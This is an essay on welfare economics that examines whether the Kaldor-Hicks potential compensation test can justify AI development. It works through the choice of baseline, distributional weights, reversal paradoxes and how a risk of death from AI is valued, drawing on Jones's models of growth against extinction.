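# Hypothetical and Actual Compensation for People Exposed to AI Risk

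## The potential compensation test and the argument about AI

The potential compensation test is a rule in welfare economics, which ranks policies by how well off they leave people. A change passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. Economists also call it the Kaldor-Hicks test, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who each published a version in 1939. It is the usual theoretical basis for cost-benefit analysis.

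One defence of developing artificial intelligence has the same structure. AI will make many people richer and perhaps healthier. Some people will also lose their livelihoods, and AI may expose many more to serious harm, including death. According to this defence, development is worth its dangers if the gains are so large that the gainers could compensate for every loss. The gainers are the people who are better off with AI development than without it, before any compensation. The exposed are the people who bear a risk from AI development, whether or not the harm happens.

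### Robbins, Harrod and the Corn Laws

*Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, explains that nineteenth-century utilitarians treated happiness as a quantity that could in principle be measured and added up across people. Many English economists concluded that money should be moved from rich to poor, because an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving it raises total satisfaction.

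The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932), in his essay on the nature and significance of economic science, argued that economists cannot scientifically compare one person's satisfaction with another's. They can find out whether someone prefers one thing to another by asking, or by watching what the person chooses. No such check can settle whether a man with £1,000 a year gets more satisfaction from his income than a man with twice as much. Each may insist that he does, and a blood test would not measure their satisfaction. Robbins imagined a visitor who claims that his own caste gets ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as an inferior caste does. We might find the claim hateful, but we could not show it to be false. Robbins was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, and thought that societies which assume anything else are unstable, but he objected to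 presenting that assumption as a scientific finding.

*Optimum saving and growth* (Boianovsky, 2015) traces the compensation test to a 1938 presidential address by the Oxford economist Roy Harrod, which used the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws as its example. The Corn Laws restricted grain imports and kept the price of grain high. Their repeal in 1846 helped people who bought bread and hurt landlords. Almost every economist called repeal a gain for the country. But according to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Harrod held that the country's gain could exceed the landlords' loss only if one treated everyone affected as equal in some sense, a step Robbins thought unwarranted. Without that step, economists could recommend nothing, and the economist as adviser would be "completely stultified", a phrase Kaldor later quoted. Robbins replied the same year, in a comment reprinted as *Interpersonal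 Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), and called the practical implications of their differences "very slender". Kaldor and Hicks wanted a way to give advice without comparing utility between people.

### Why almost every policy has losers

A Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. *The Costly Betrayal of Cost-Benefit's Promise* (Cayford, 2023) gives an example. Janet has a piece of pie that is worth less than a dollar to her and more than a dollar to Albert. If she sells it to him for a dollar, both are better off by their own judgment, and nobody has to know which of them benefits more.

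Unlike a sale, a law binds people who haven't agreed to it. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, gave a general reason why policies fail to be Pareto improvements. In a market economy, any ordinary policy change alters prices, and any price change helps people on one side of the market and hurts those on the other. Cheaper grain, for example, helps people who eat it and hurts those who sell it for a living. New technology also creates winners and losers. If software drafts a contract for a hundredth of a lawyer's fee, clients gain and some lawyers lose. An economist who approved only Pareto improvements could not have approved the repeal of the Corn Laws or most other policies.

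### Kaldor's answer and Hicks's version

Kaldor set a weaker requirement in his reply, a short note of 1939. In the passage quoted in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, he says the economist only has to show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating everyone who suffers from the reform.

Suppose buyers of bread would give up to £100 million a year for repeal, and landlords would need £60 million a year to be as well off as before. Repeal passes the test because the buyers could pay the landlords £60 million and still be £40 million better off. This requires no comparison between a landlord's satisfaction and a labourer's, since each sum comes from one person's ranking of his own positions and the economist adds and subtracts only money. Kaldor wrote that whether the landlords should in fact receive their £60 million is "a political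 question on which the economist, qua economist, could hardly pronounce an opinion". Whether repeal passes the test therefore doesn't depend on what actually happened to the landlords after 1846.

Hicks took up the idea within months and built it into a general theory. He compared judging an economy's efficiency to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that all work on different principles. The investigator can substitute his own thermometer, as prophets and social reformers do. He can average the readings, but then he has to weight them, and there is no economic reason to choose one set of weights over another, even equal weights. Or he can follow Kaldor and look for changes that could raise some readings without lowering any.

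In the formal version of the test, an economy is at an optimum when no reorganisation of the kind Hicks called "permitted" remains to be made. At first Hicks permitted only reorganisations that leave nobody worse off. Because no simple reform would qualify, he widened the term to cover any reorganisation that would allow compensation and still show a net advantage. He justified this by saying that "we can always suppose" that the government compensates the losers out of public revenue. But since the compensation is only supposed, a reorganisation can pass the wider test even if people lose their living and are never compensated.

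Later writers gave Hicks's name to a separate test. According to *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics* (Glick and Lozada, 2021), the Kaldor test approves a change if its supporters could compensate its opponents, while the Hicks test rejects a change if its opponents would be better off paying its supporters enough to give it up. Hicks's 1939 paper contains the same criterion as Kaldor's, and "potential compensation test" here always means that criterion. It can approve both a change and its reversal, which is a known logical flaw.

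### Victims, remedies and inventions

Hicks closed his paper with remarks on actual compensation, meaning a transfer that someone really makes to people who lose or bear a risk. These remarks are directly relevant to AI, but people who borrow the test tend to forget them.

Hicks observed that past reforms had usually gone through amid a clash of interests and without compensation, so economic progress had left a "roll of victims" long enough to give sound policy a bad name. He was partly complaining on the victims' behalf and partly warning reformers. He thought an economist who finds the effects of an uncompensated reform deplorable will nominally acknowledge its efficiency but reject it in practice, and could easily come to judge reforms by their fairness alone.

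Hicks's remedy was "thinking of every economic reform in close conjunction with some measure of compensation". The economist should approve a reform only if the combined effects of the reform and the payment are good. Almost any way of raising the money, such as a change in taxes, will affect production, and any loss it causes counts against the reform. Hicks expected many reforms with only a small gain to fail once economists counted this loss. By that standard, anyone who says that those who gain from AI could compensate the people exposed to its risks should explain how they would do it and what it would cost.

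Hicks's remark about inventions, however, counts against compensation. He did not believe that losers always have a claim to payment. He wrote that whether to pay them is a question of distribution, on which interests conflict and there is no generally acceptable principle. In a footnote he described the "typical hard-boiled attitude" that no one should be compensated, because people ought to have allowed for such risks. He saw some merit in this view and thought it probably decisive for ordinary changes that raise productivity, "such as inventions". But he added that always treating it as decisive seriously weakens the case for pursuing efficiency in other ways.

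AI is an invention, so a defender of uncompensated development can fairly cite this footnote. But its argument depends on people being able to foresee their losses and prepare for them. A weaver or a translator can see that machines may one day do the work, and can save or retrain. It is much harder to say how a person could have prepared for a catastrophe that someone else's research project might cause. Hicks was writing about losses of income, and the paper does not extend the argument to risks of death.

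In these pages, Kaldor left payment to politics, and Hicks denied that it is always due. *Welfare Economics* likewise records that Kaldor explicitly rejected any requirement that everyone actually end up better off. What the two founders wrote is therefore hard to reconcile with Cayford's reading, which takes the same pages as proof that both required actual payment. Cayford also holds that later economists betrayed them. Cayford is more convincing in pointing out that Hicks wanted economists to keep compensation in mind and to count its cost.

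### From the test to cost-benefit analysis

Engineers and economists were adding up benefits in money long before 1939. In 1844 the French engineer Jules Dupuit argued that a bridge could be worth building even if its tolls never covered its cost, because users would have paid more than the toll rather than go without it. The extra amount they would have paid is called consumer's surplus. Economists had worried that adding one person's surplus to another's amounted to comparing their satisfactions. Hicks reinterpreted the surplus as the compensation consumers would need if they lost the good. On that reading, if a project's benefits exceed its costs, the people who gain could compensate those who lose. This seemed to justify adding up benefits without judging who deserves what.

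The potential compensation test is now so closely connected to cost-benefit analysis that Glick and Lozada, severe critics of both, treat them as the same criterion. Cayford notes that in the United States, executive orders from Reagan to Biden have required agencies to justify major policies by cost-benefit analysis. Few analysts need to mention compensation, and readers can easily take a positive total as a finding that society is better off. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, makes the more modest claim that the test is best regarded as a test of economic efficiency.

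### The argument about AI

A recent example is *AI and the Economy*, by the economist Ali Zeytoon-Nejad (2026). He grants that AI will produce winners and losers, as nearly every major technology has. He thinks the relevant question is whether the gains exceed the costs and whether institutions can manage the adjustment, and he writes that for most earlier technological revolutions the answer has been yes. He expects the gains to go first to early adopters and owners of AI-related capital and then to spread. He thinks policy should aim to maximise the gains and help people adapt, without impeding technological progress.

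His discussion of welfare counts layoffs, retraining and market concentration among the costs. It has no entry for a risk of death or catastrophe. Nor does he argue there that the gainers could repay the losers. The nearest he comes is the point that a larger economy yields more tax revenue at the same tax rates, which governments could spend on public goods such as schools and roads. That shows where money for compensation might come from, but a road open to everyone is not a payment to a person who has lost a job. So Zeytoon-Nejad compares gains with costs and leans towards going ahead, and a reader who wants a compensation argument has to supply the step in between. With that step added, and with the danger to the exposed counted as a loss, the argument makes three claims:

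1. The gains from AI development exceed the losses.
2. The gainers could repay the exposed and still be better off.
3. Development is therefore justified without payment.

Each needs its own check, because evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

The claim that the gains exceed the losses is a forecast, and whoever makes it has to specify what is being compared. The result depends on what would happen without the project, whose gains and losses are counted, and how much money is treated as equivalent to a small chance of dying. A projection of national income does not settle these questions, and neither does the record of past technologies unless AI's dangers resemble theirs. Hicks himself warned that people can tell whether an optimum has been reached only after the event. Wise policy can secure at most a planned optimum, which may turn out badly if the plan rests on wrong expectations.

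A gain of £100 million is enough to repay a loss of £60 million if every gain is money in hand and moving the money costs nothing. But suppose that AI is worth $100 billion to the gainers, that the exposed would need $90 billion, and that a fifth of every dollar is lost in the transfer, through administration or because taxes change how people work and invest. The gainers would have to give up $112.5 billion to deliver $90 billion, which is more than AI is worth to them. Some gains, such as a longer life, cannot be handed over, and no one can repay a person who has died. Boianovsky reports that by 1963 Harrod had come to think that economists cannot apply the compensation principle where a change alters the distribution of income and compensation is impracticable.

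No economic measurement can supply the step from there to "justified without payment". Kaldor left the question of payment to politics, and Hicks found no principle that everyone could accept. Robbins had gone further, arguing that even if economists could prove that a policy raises total satisfaction, it would not follow that anyone ought to carry it out. A defender of AI development who accepts the first two claims therefore still needs a moral or political premise, which might be that the people exposed should have allowed for the risk, that they will share in the benefits anyway, or that a large enough total gain excuses an unpaid loss. Opponents can answer that people are not compensated unless they are actually paid, or that they have a right not to bear such a risk at all. Such a right would change the question. *Welfare Economics* points out that the compensation principle applies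 where the law is neutral between the competing interests. In its example, if everyone agreed on a right to peace and quiet, the law would stop an airline from disturbing a neighbourhood regardless of what the flights were worth.

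## Running the test: baseline, groups and sums

To check whether the gains from AI exceed the losses, an analyst names the project, chooses a baseline situation to compare it with, lists the groups of people affected, finds each person's compensating variation and adds up the results. A compensating variation is the amount of money a person would have to pay or receive after a change to be as well off as before it.

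Suppose an AI project affects a hundred people. Ten gainers have incomes of $1,000,000 and gain $100,000 each. Ninety exposed people have incomes of $60,000 and lose $6,000 each. The losses are all financial, because we would need to put a dollar value on a risk of death before including it in the sum.

### The project and the baseline

"AI" is too broad to be a project. A company or government can build a particular system now, later, or with more safeguards, and each option has its own gains and losses. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to build quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

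The point of the surgery comparison is that the baseline, a world without AI, is also dangerous. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that without superintelligence 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and some risk to humanity's survival remains. But those deaths are a reason to build AI only to the extent that AI would prevent them, and a two-year delay forgoes only two years of AI's benefits.

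To see how much the baseline matters, suppose a rival will build a similar system if the developer holds back. The rival's system would give the ten gainers $70,000 each and cost each exposed person the same $6,000. Suppose also that the developer could wait and add safeguards. The gainers would then get $90,000 each, and the exposed people would lose only $1,000 each.

| Building now, compared with | Each of 10 gainers | Each of 90 exposed | Total |
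|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | +$100,000 | −$6,000 | +$460,000 |
| A rival builds it anyway | +$30,000 | $0 | +$300,000 |
| Building later with more safeguards | +$10,000 | −$5,000 | −$350,000 |

Building now passes against the first two baselines and fails against the third, although the project is the same in every row.

If the baseline is that a rival builds the system, the exposed people would lose $6,000 each in any case, so building now is a Pareto improvement and there is no loss to repay. If the harm were $12,000 each, whoever built the system, building now would fail the test by $80,000 against a baseline of "no AI" but still pass against the rival baseline.

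This baseline depends on the prediction that the rival would build anyway, but the rival may be building only because this developer is. If two developers each cite the other, both projects pass and neither analysis includes what the ninety people lose. A government that can stop both developers should also compare the projects with "no AI", since that is one of its options. The analyst has to use the same baseline for gains and losses. A defender of AI who counts the full $100,000 per gainer, but dismisses the harm because a rival would have caused it, is taking the gains from one row of the table and the losses from another.

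Economic theory does not determine which row to use. The legal scholars Neil Buchanan and Michael Dorf argue that efficiency analysis is circular because it needs a baseline of property rights, which are products of law. Choi, in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* (2023), replies that the Kaldor-Hicks test needs no privileged baseline because it can compare any two fully described worlds, each with its own laws. That answers the charge of circularity, but someone still has to decide which two worlds to compare. For AI, the sensible choice is to compare building now with every option the decision-maker really has.

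### Groups and compensating variations

The same person can gain from AI in one way and lose in another. Suppose a translator's income falls by $10,000 because of AI, while cheaper legal advice and software are worth $4,000 to her. A payment of $6,000 would make her as well off as before, so her compensating variation is −$6,000.

Lozada (2021) gives the definition in symbols. Let v(p, m) be the level of well-being a person can reach at prices p with income m. If a change takes prices from p₀ to p₁ and income from m₀ to m₁, the compensating variation CV is the number that makes

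v(p₁, m₁ − CV) = v(p₀, m₀).

For a gainer, CV is positive and equals her willingness to pay, the most she would give for the change. For a loser, CV is negative, and its size is her willingness to accept, the least she would take to put up with the change. The analyst calculates CV at the new prices, p₁, which causes problems when prices change a lot.

A group's average can understate the losses within it. If 45 of the 90 exposed people lose $20,000 each and the other 45 gain $8,000 each, the average is still −$6,000 and the project's total is still +$460,000. But repaying everyone who loses takes $900,000 instead of $540,000. If only the ten rich gainers paid, each would keep $10,000 rather than $46,000.

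Some of the people affected may not exist yet. Choi notes that if a policy leads parents to have additional children, the worlds with and without the policy are no longer comparable, because nobody could compensate those children for a move to the world without them. Any AI project that changes who is born has the same problem, and offering more money does not solve it.

### What a dollar counts for

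In the original group of a hundred people, ten gain $100,000 each, or $1,000,000 in total, and ninety lose $6,000 each, or $540,000 in total. The net gain is $460,000, so the project passes. If the gainers compensate the losers, and moving the money costs nothing, each gainer gives up $54,000 and keeps $46,000, and the exposed people are as well off as before. If the gainers don't pay, ninety of the hundred people are worse off, but the net gain is still $460,000.

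Kanbur (2005), in *Pareto's Revenge*, argues that when nobody pays compensation, a positive total shows an improvement only if one accepts the value judgement that gains and losses can be added without weights. Kanbur would rather state that judgement openly and allow others. One alternative is to add the logarithms of people's incomes. Equal percentage changes then count about equally, and an extra dollar counts in inverse proportion to the recipient's income. A dollar for someone with an income of $60,000 counts almost 17 times as much as a dollar for someone with an income of $1,000,000.

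With logarithms, whether the project passes depends on whether the gainers actually compensate the exposed. Without compensation, each gainer's rise from $1,000,000 to $1,100,000 adds about 0.095, or 0.95 for all ten. Each exposed person's fall from $60,000 to $54,000 subtracts about 0.105, or 9.5 for all ninety, so the project fails badly. If the gainers pay, the exposed have no loss, the gainers' total rise is worth about 0.45, and the project passes.

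The unpaid project fails if a dollar to an exposed person counts for more than about 1.85 times a dollar to a gainer, whether or not utility is logarithmic. Economists call such multipliers distributional weights. Adler, in *Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights*, traces a literature in favour of them back to the 1950s. *Incorporating Social Welfare in Program-Evaluation and Treatment Choice* (2021) notes that adding compensating variations assumes an extra dollar has the same social value whoever receives it.

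Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency without Apology*, argue for leaving the weights out to preserve a "core" benefit-cost analysis as a standard procedure for assessing efficiency alone. This is reasonable if readers treat the +$460,000 as a measure of efficiency and judge distribution separately. It doesn't support reading the figure as proof that the hundred people are better off as a group.

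Choi defends unweighted dollars against the charge that they favour the rich. The legal scholar Zachary Liscow had argued that a government guided by willingness to pay will build more parks for rich people, because they can pay more. Choi answers that it also matters who funds the parks. In 2017 the average taxpayer in the top tenth of US incomes paid about 190 times as much federal income tax as the average taxpayer in the bottom half, and a new national park is unlikely to benefit the rich 190 times as much. This reply works for public spending funded by progressive taxes, but it gives little support to using unweighted dollars for a private AI project whose costs fall on people with $60,000. Choi also grants that legal rules have no source of funds to consider.

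Kanbur came to think that weights are not enough either. Suppose a reform makes one poor person better off by 100 and another equally poor person worse off by 30, while a redesigned version would make each of them better off by 30. Simple addition favours the original, 70 to 60. Kanbur prefers the redesign despite its smaller total, because one poor person's gain does not cancel another's loss. In the AI example, this counts in favour of the version with more safeguards, even where its total is smaller.

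### Who starts with what

Suppose a developer values building a system at $60,000. The people exposed to it would need $100,000 to accept it, but they are poor and could pay only $20,000 to stop it.

Building fails Kaldor's test because a developer who gains $60,000 cannot pay the exposed $100,000 in compensation. Under the test later writers named after Hicks, the exposed would have to pay the developer to give up the project. They have $20,000 and the developer wants $60,000, so building passes that test. Everyone's preferences are the same in both tests, but the first requires the developer to buy permission to build, while the second requires the exposed to buy safety.

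Kaldor's test also favors the status quo. If the system has not been built, building it fails the test. If it is already running, shutting it down fails too, because the exposed people, who would gain, can offer only $20,000, and the developer, who would lose, needs $60,000. A developer therefore gets a better result by building first and submitting to the test later than by waiting.

Choi describes a sharper case, from the legal scholar Duncan Kennedy, in which two people are stranded in a desert with one glass of water that will save a life. Whoever holds the glass would not sell it for any sum, so a rule based on willingness to pay and accept leaves it with whoever had it first. In Lozada's example, a theft passes the test, apart from its effects on incentives, if the thief is rich enough to have paid the owner's price, and fails if the thief is too poor.

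Wealth explains part of the gap between $100,000 and $20,000, since people cannot pay money they don't have. Choi adds that people often demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it. An analyst who asks the public what it would pay for AI safety will therefore get a much smaller number than one who asks what it would need to be paid to go without it. Choosing between these questions means deciding whether the public already has a claim to that safety.

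### When a change and its reverse both pass

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed how the test can approve both a change and the change back, which is called a reversal. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses an example by the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, with two people and two goods. Both people would rather have one unit of each good than two units of either.

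| | Person 1 has | Person 2 has |
|---|---|---|
| State X | two of A | one of B |
| State Y | one of A | two of B |

In the move from X to Y, person 2 gains a unit of B and could give it to person 1. Person 1 would then have one of each good, which he prefers to the two units of A he had in X, and person 2 would be back to one unit of B, so the move passes the test. In the move from Y to X, person 1 gains a unit of A and could give it to person 2. She would then have one of each good, which she prefers to the two units of B she had in Y, and person 1 would be back to one unit of A. This move also passes, so the test ranks each state above the other.

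Just and colleagues think this matters little in practice, but they go too far in arguing that, with fixed production possibilities, a reversal needs an inferior good, meaning one that people want less of as they get richer. Suppose each person's satisfaction is the square root of his units of A plus the square root of his units of B. Neither good is inferior, because richer people want more of both. One of each gives 2, and two of the same good give about 1.41, so both moves still pass the test. The proof in the paper measures all compensation in a single good, while in this example person 2 compensates in B and person 1 compensates in A.

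Two other points from Just and colleagues are more convincing. If people actually pay compensation at every step, each move is a Pareto improvement, so no cycle can arise. They also find no reversals when a new technology lets the economy produce everything it could before, and more. Many inventions do this, but AI may not if it brings more software and medicine but takes away some privacy or security that people can't buy back with the new wealth. The old economy could then supply something the new one cannot, and they agree that reversals can happen with ordinary goods under that condition.

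### Scitovsky's and Samuelson's repairs

Under Scitovsky's double test, a change is an improvement only if the gainers could compensate the losers afterwards, and if redistributing what people had before the change could not have made everyone better off than the change does. The move from X to Y meets the first condition but fails the second, so neither state counts as better.

The double test removes direct reversals, but Gorman (1955) showed that it is not transitive. HET Website's *The Paretian System* gives an example in which the test ranks G above D, and D above F, without ranking G above F. If a committee is choosing among three plans for AI, the order in which it compares them could therefore affect which one it picks. Another weakness, described in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law*, is that two states with the same totals of goods can get different verdicts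 just because people have divided the goods differently.

Samuelson (1950), in *Evaluation of Real National Income*, wanted the comparison to cover every possible division of the goods. A state's utility frontier is the set of best combinations of well-being that can be reached by sharing out its goods in different ways. On Samuelson's criterion, Y is better than X only if Y's whole frontier lies outside X's, so that for any way of sharing out X there is some way of sharing out Y that everyone prefers. With the square-root preferences above, X and Y have the same frontier, so neither is better. The drawback is that frontiers often cross, and then the test gives no ranking.

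A change that hurts everyone can pass even this stricter test. Lozada proves that any increase in the total of some good, with no decrease in any other, passes Kaldor's test however people end up sharing the goods. Suppose two people start with one unit each of A and B. A change then adds one unit of B, but leaves person 1 with both units of A and person 2 with all three of B. With the same preferences, person 1's utility falls from 2 to 1.41 and person 2's from 2 to about 1.73. The change passes Kaldor's test because they could have shared the goods better, and Samuelson's because the larger total moves the whole frontier outward. A forecast that AI will increase output of everything would therefore describe a change that passes even the strictest of these tests, but it would not show that anyone gains.

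### Adding compensating variations

In practice, analysts rarely draw utility frontiers. Instead, they add up compensating variations and check whether the total is positive. Boadway (1974), in *The Welfare Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, found that the total can be positive for both a change and its reverse, even when the gainers could not compensate the losers in either direction.

In a small example, Adam and Eve share an economy with 20 acres of land and 100 bushels of grain. Eve has no use for land, so Adam has all of it. Adam judges how well off he is by multiplying his acres by his bushels. Grain always costs $1 a bushel. At first Adam has 20 bushels and Eve has 80. Since Adam has as many bushels as acres, he would swap them one for one, so land is worth $1 an acre. Then 60 bushels pass from Eve to Adam, leaving him with 80, or four for every acre, so land is now worth $4 an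 acre.

At the new prices, Adam's land and grain are worth $160. A bundle of 10 acres and 40 bushels would cost $80 and leave him as well off as he was at first, because 10 × 40 equals 20 × 20. His compensating variation is therefore $160 − $80, or +$80. Eve has lost 60 bushels, so hers is −$60. The total is +$20.

Now the 60 bushels go back to Eve. Land is worth $1 an acre again, and Adam's holdings are worth $40. To be as well off as he was with 80 bushels, he would need 40 acres and 40 bushels, because 40 × 40 equals 20 × 80. Those would cost $80, so his compensating variation is −$40. Eve's is +$60, so the total is again +$20.

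The economy has apparently gained $20 twice with the same land and grain throughout, but nobody could collect the money. To pay Eve $80 after the first move, Adam would have to sell ten acres at $4 each, and no one else wants land. He can give her at most 60 bushels, exactly what she lost, without ending up worse off than he was at first.

*The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations* (Blackorby and Donaldson, 1990) shows that this is not unusual. When the government can transfer money freely between people, a positive sum is necessary but not sufficient for a potential Pareto improvement. Reversals can be ruled out only if all households have almost identical preferences of a special kind, which they don't in real economies. According to *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law*, the sum is a less consistent guide than the compensation test it is supposed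 to implement.

In *The Boadway Paradox Revisited*, Johansson and Kriström (2022) propose to avoid the paradox by calculating the variations in a compensated equilibrium, using the prices that would hold once people had been compensated. In the example, Adam would give back the 60 bushels, land would return to $1 an acre and the extra $20 would disappear. The method requires an analyst to predict prices that will never occur if nobody pays the compensation.

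### Why AI makes the price problem worse

All of this is harmless if relative prices stay the same, meaning that no good becomes cheaper or more expensive compared with the others. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law calls this the standard assumption of cost-benefit studies and says applied economists must hope price changes are not too large. Choi thinks the problem may be fairly small in practice, because most policies have little effect on relative prices overall. That is a fair defence for a bridge or a car-safety rule.

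That defence is weak in the case of advanced AI. If software comes to do most paid mental work, legal drafting, programming and diagnosis will become much cheaper relative to land, electricity and human care. Wages may fall relative to income from owning computers and buildings. Such changes are a large part of what people mean when they say AI will transform the economy.

Both sides of the sum then become unreliable. Much of the gainers' wealth may consist of land, chips and company shares whose prices AI has pushed up. If the owners all tried to sell enough to repay everyone, those prices would fall, much as Adam would find no buyer for his ten acres. On the losers' side, $6,000 would restore the translator at today's rents, but not if rents doubled. Forecasts of national income have the same problem. Samuelson showed that when relative prices shift, we can't tell from a rise in the money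 value of a society's consumption whether its utility frontier has moved outward.

An analyst can at least check for a reversal by doing the sum twice, once with compensating variations, which use the new prices, and once with equivalent variations, which use the old ones. A person's equivalent variation is the amount of money that would make her as well off without the change as she would be with it. When grain passes from Eve to Adam, the compensating variations add up to +$20 and the equivalent variations to −$20, so the verdict depends on which prices the analyst uses. If both totals for an AI project are positive, reversing the project will not also pass the test, though the gainers may still be unable to compensate the losers.

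## Applying the test to a risk of death

The hundred people in the earlier example lost only money. If they also faced a risk of death, an analyst would need each person's compensating variation for that risk.

### How a small risk gets a price

Few people would agree to be killed tomorrow for any sum, but nearly everyone accepts small dangers for small rewards. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is the total price of many small risks, not a sum that anyone in the group has agreed to die for.

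Shulman and Thornley describe how researchers estimate the value of a statistical life in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Researchers survey people directly, or they look at what people pay for smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wages, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

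### The bill for a 1% risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a round figure of $10 million for the value of a statistical life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death from AI is then worth 1% × $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. This is more than a year's US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. The sum can exceed a year's output because avoiding the risk protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more.

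To compensate US residents alone, the gainers would have to be able to pay about 340 million people $100,000 each, or $34 trillion. In a Stanford article on Jones's work, Gilson (2026) puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion. If AI permanently raised US output by a tenth, the extra $3.1 trillion a year would add up to $34 trillion in about eleven years, before any discounting. A defender of AI who expects very large gains can therefore claim with some plausibility that they exceed that amount.

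Jones himself uses the $100,000 to work out how much to spend on making AI safer, taking it for granted that AI will arrive. In his baseline case the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, even with no weight on future generations. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

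Shulman and Thornley make a similar case for spending against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that a programme costing less than $400 billion would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Even at $7 million a life and a steep discount for delay, the benefit is $646 billion, about 80% of which goes to Americans who are already alive. The least certain input is the 0.1-point reduction, which they defend as a modest assumption but don't estimate in detail.

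In both calculations people spend their own money to reduce a danger to themselves, so it makes sense to ask what they would pay. A developer who wants to expose them to a danger has to ask instead what they would accept as compensation.

### Why the price rises faster than the risk

In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the same multiplication gives $500,000 per person and $170 trillion for the United States. At 100%, it gives $10 million per person, though few people would agree to certain death for that sum.

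John Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, explains that money is of little or no use to someone who dies, so the likelier a person is to die, the less any given payment is worth to her. The payment needed to compensate her therefore rises faster than the risk. Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?*, says that there is probably some risk short of certain death for which no payment would be enough.

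A function used by Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, shows how fast this can happen. Set a person's present consumption at 1, count death as zero, and let the value of living with consumption c be 7 − 1/c. Her life now has a value of 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. If she faces a risk p, the least she would accept is the permanent rise in consumption that makes

(1 − p)(7 − 1/c) = 6.

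To avoid the risk, she would accept at most a permanent cut in consumption to the level c at which 7 − 1/c = 6(1 − p). The table compares both amounts with simple multiplication, which values a 1% risk at 6% of her consumption.

| Risk of death | Simple multiplication | Most she would give up to avoid it | Least she would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 23% | 46% |
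| 10% | 60% | 38% | 200% |
| 15% | 90% | 47% | no amount |

At a 1% risk of death, correcting the multiplication would raise the $34 trillion by less than a tenth. At 10%, the multiplication gives less than a third of the smallest payment she would accept. Above 1 in 7, or about 14%, no payment would be enough, because even unlimited wealth would raise the value of her life only from 6 to 7.

The amount she would pay to avoid the risk moves in the opposite direction and falls further behind the compensation she would need, because she can't pay more than she has. If compensation for a 10% risk were based on a survey of what people would pay to avoid it, they would get less than a fifth of what they would need. Real gaps may be wider even at 1%, because of the reluctance to give things up that Choi describes. Wage data may also understate the compensation people would need, since those who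 most dislike danger don't take dangerous jobs. Most of these studies concern risks closer to 1 in 10,000 than to 1 in 100.

### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* examines how much risk of extinction is worth taking for faster growth. In the simpler of its two models, each year that AI runs, it raises everyone's consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses when to stop. As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to another rise in consumption. Today a year of life is worth about six times what an average American consumes in a year. Continuing is worthwhile until that ratio reaches ten, which is the 10% growth divided by the 1% risk.

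How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, the logarithmic scale used earlier for incomes, society runs AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is about 1 in 3. With γ = 2, the function in the last table, society stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the stopping point is five, which is below the starting value of six, so society never starts. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures for yearly risk.

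The second model has a single risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

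When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because well-being has a ceiling. The 7.1% is half of the 1 in 7 found above because ordinary growth would have taken people part of the way to that ceiling even without AI.

The value of a longer life has no such ceiling in the model. Halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and a person can sensibly accept some risk of dying from AI in exchange for a lower risk of dying from cancer. By the same formula, when γ is 2, halving mortality would justify a risk of about 26% even with no extra growth, so almost all of the 29% comes from lower mortality. Someone who cites the model in favour of a large gamble is relying either on a forecast that AI will double human lifespans or on the assumption that utility is close to logarithmic.

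The model cannot show who should compensate whom, because everyone in it has the same income, gets the same growth and runs the same risk. The people who gain are the same people who are exposed to the risk. The 2025 paper likewise has one representative person, who pays for safety out of his own income.

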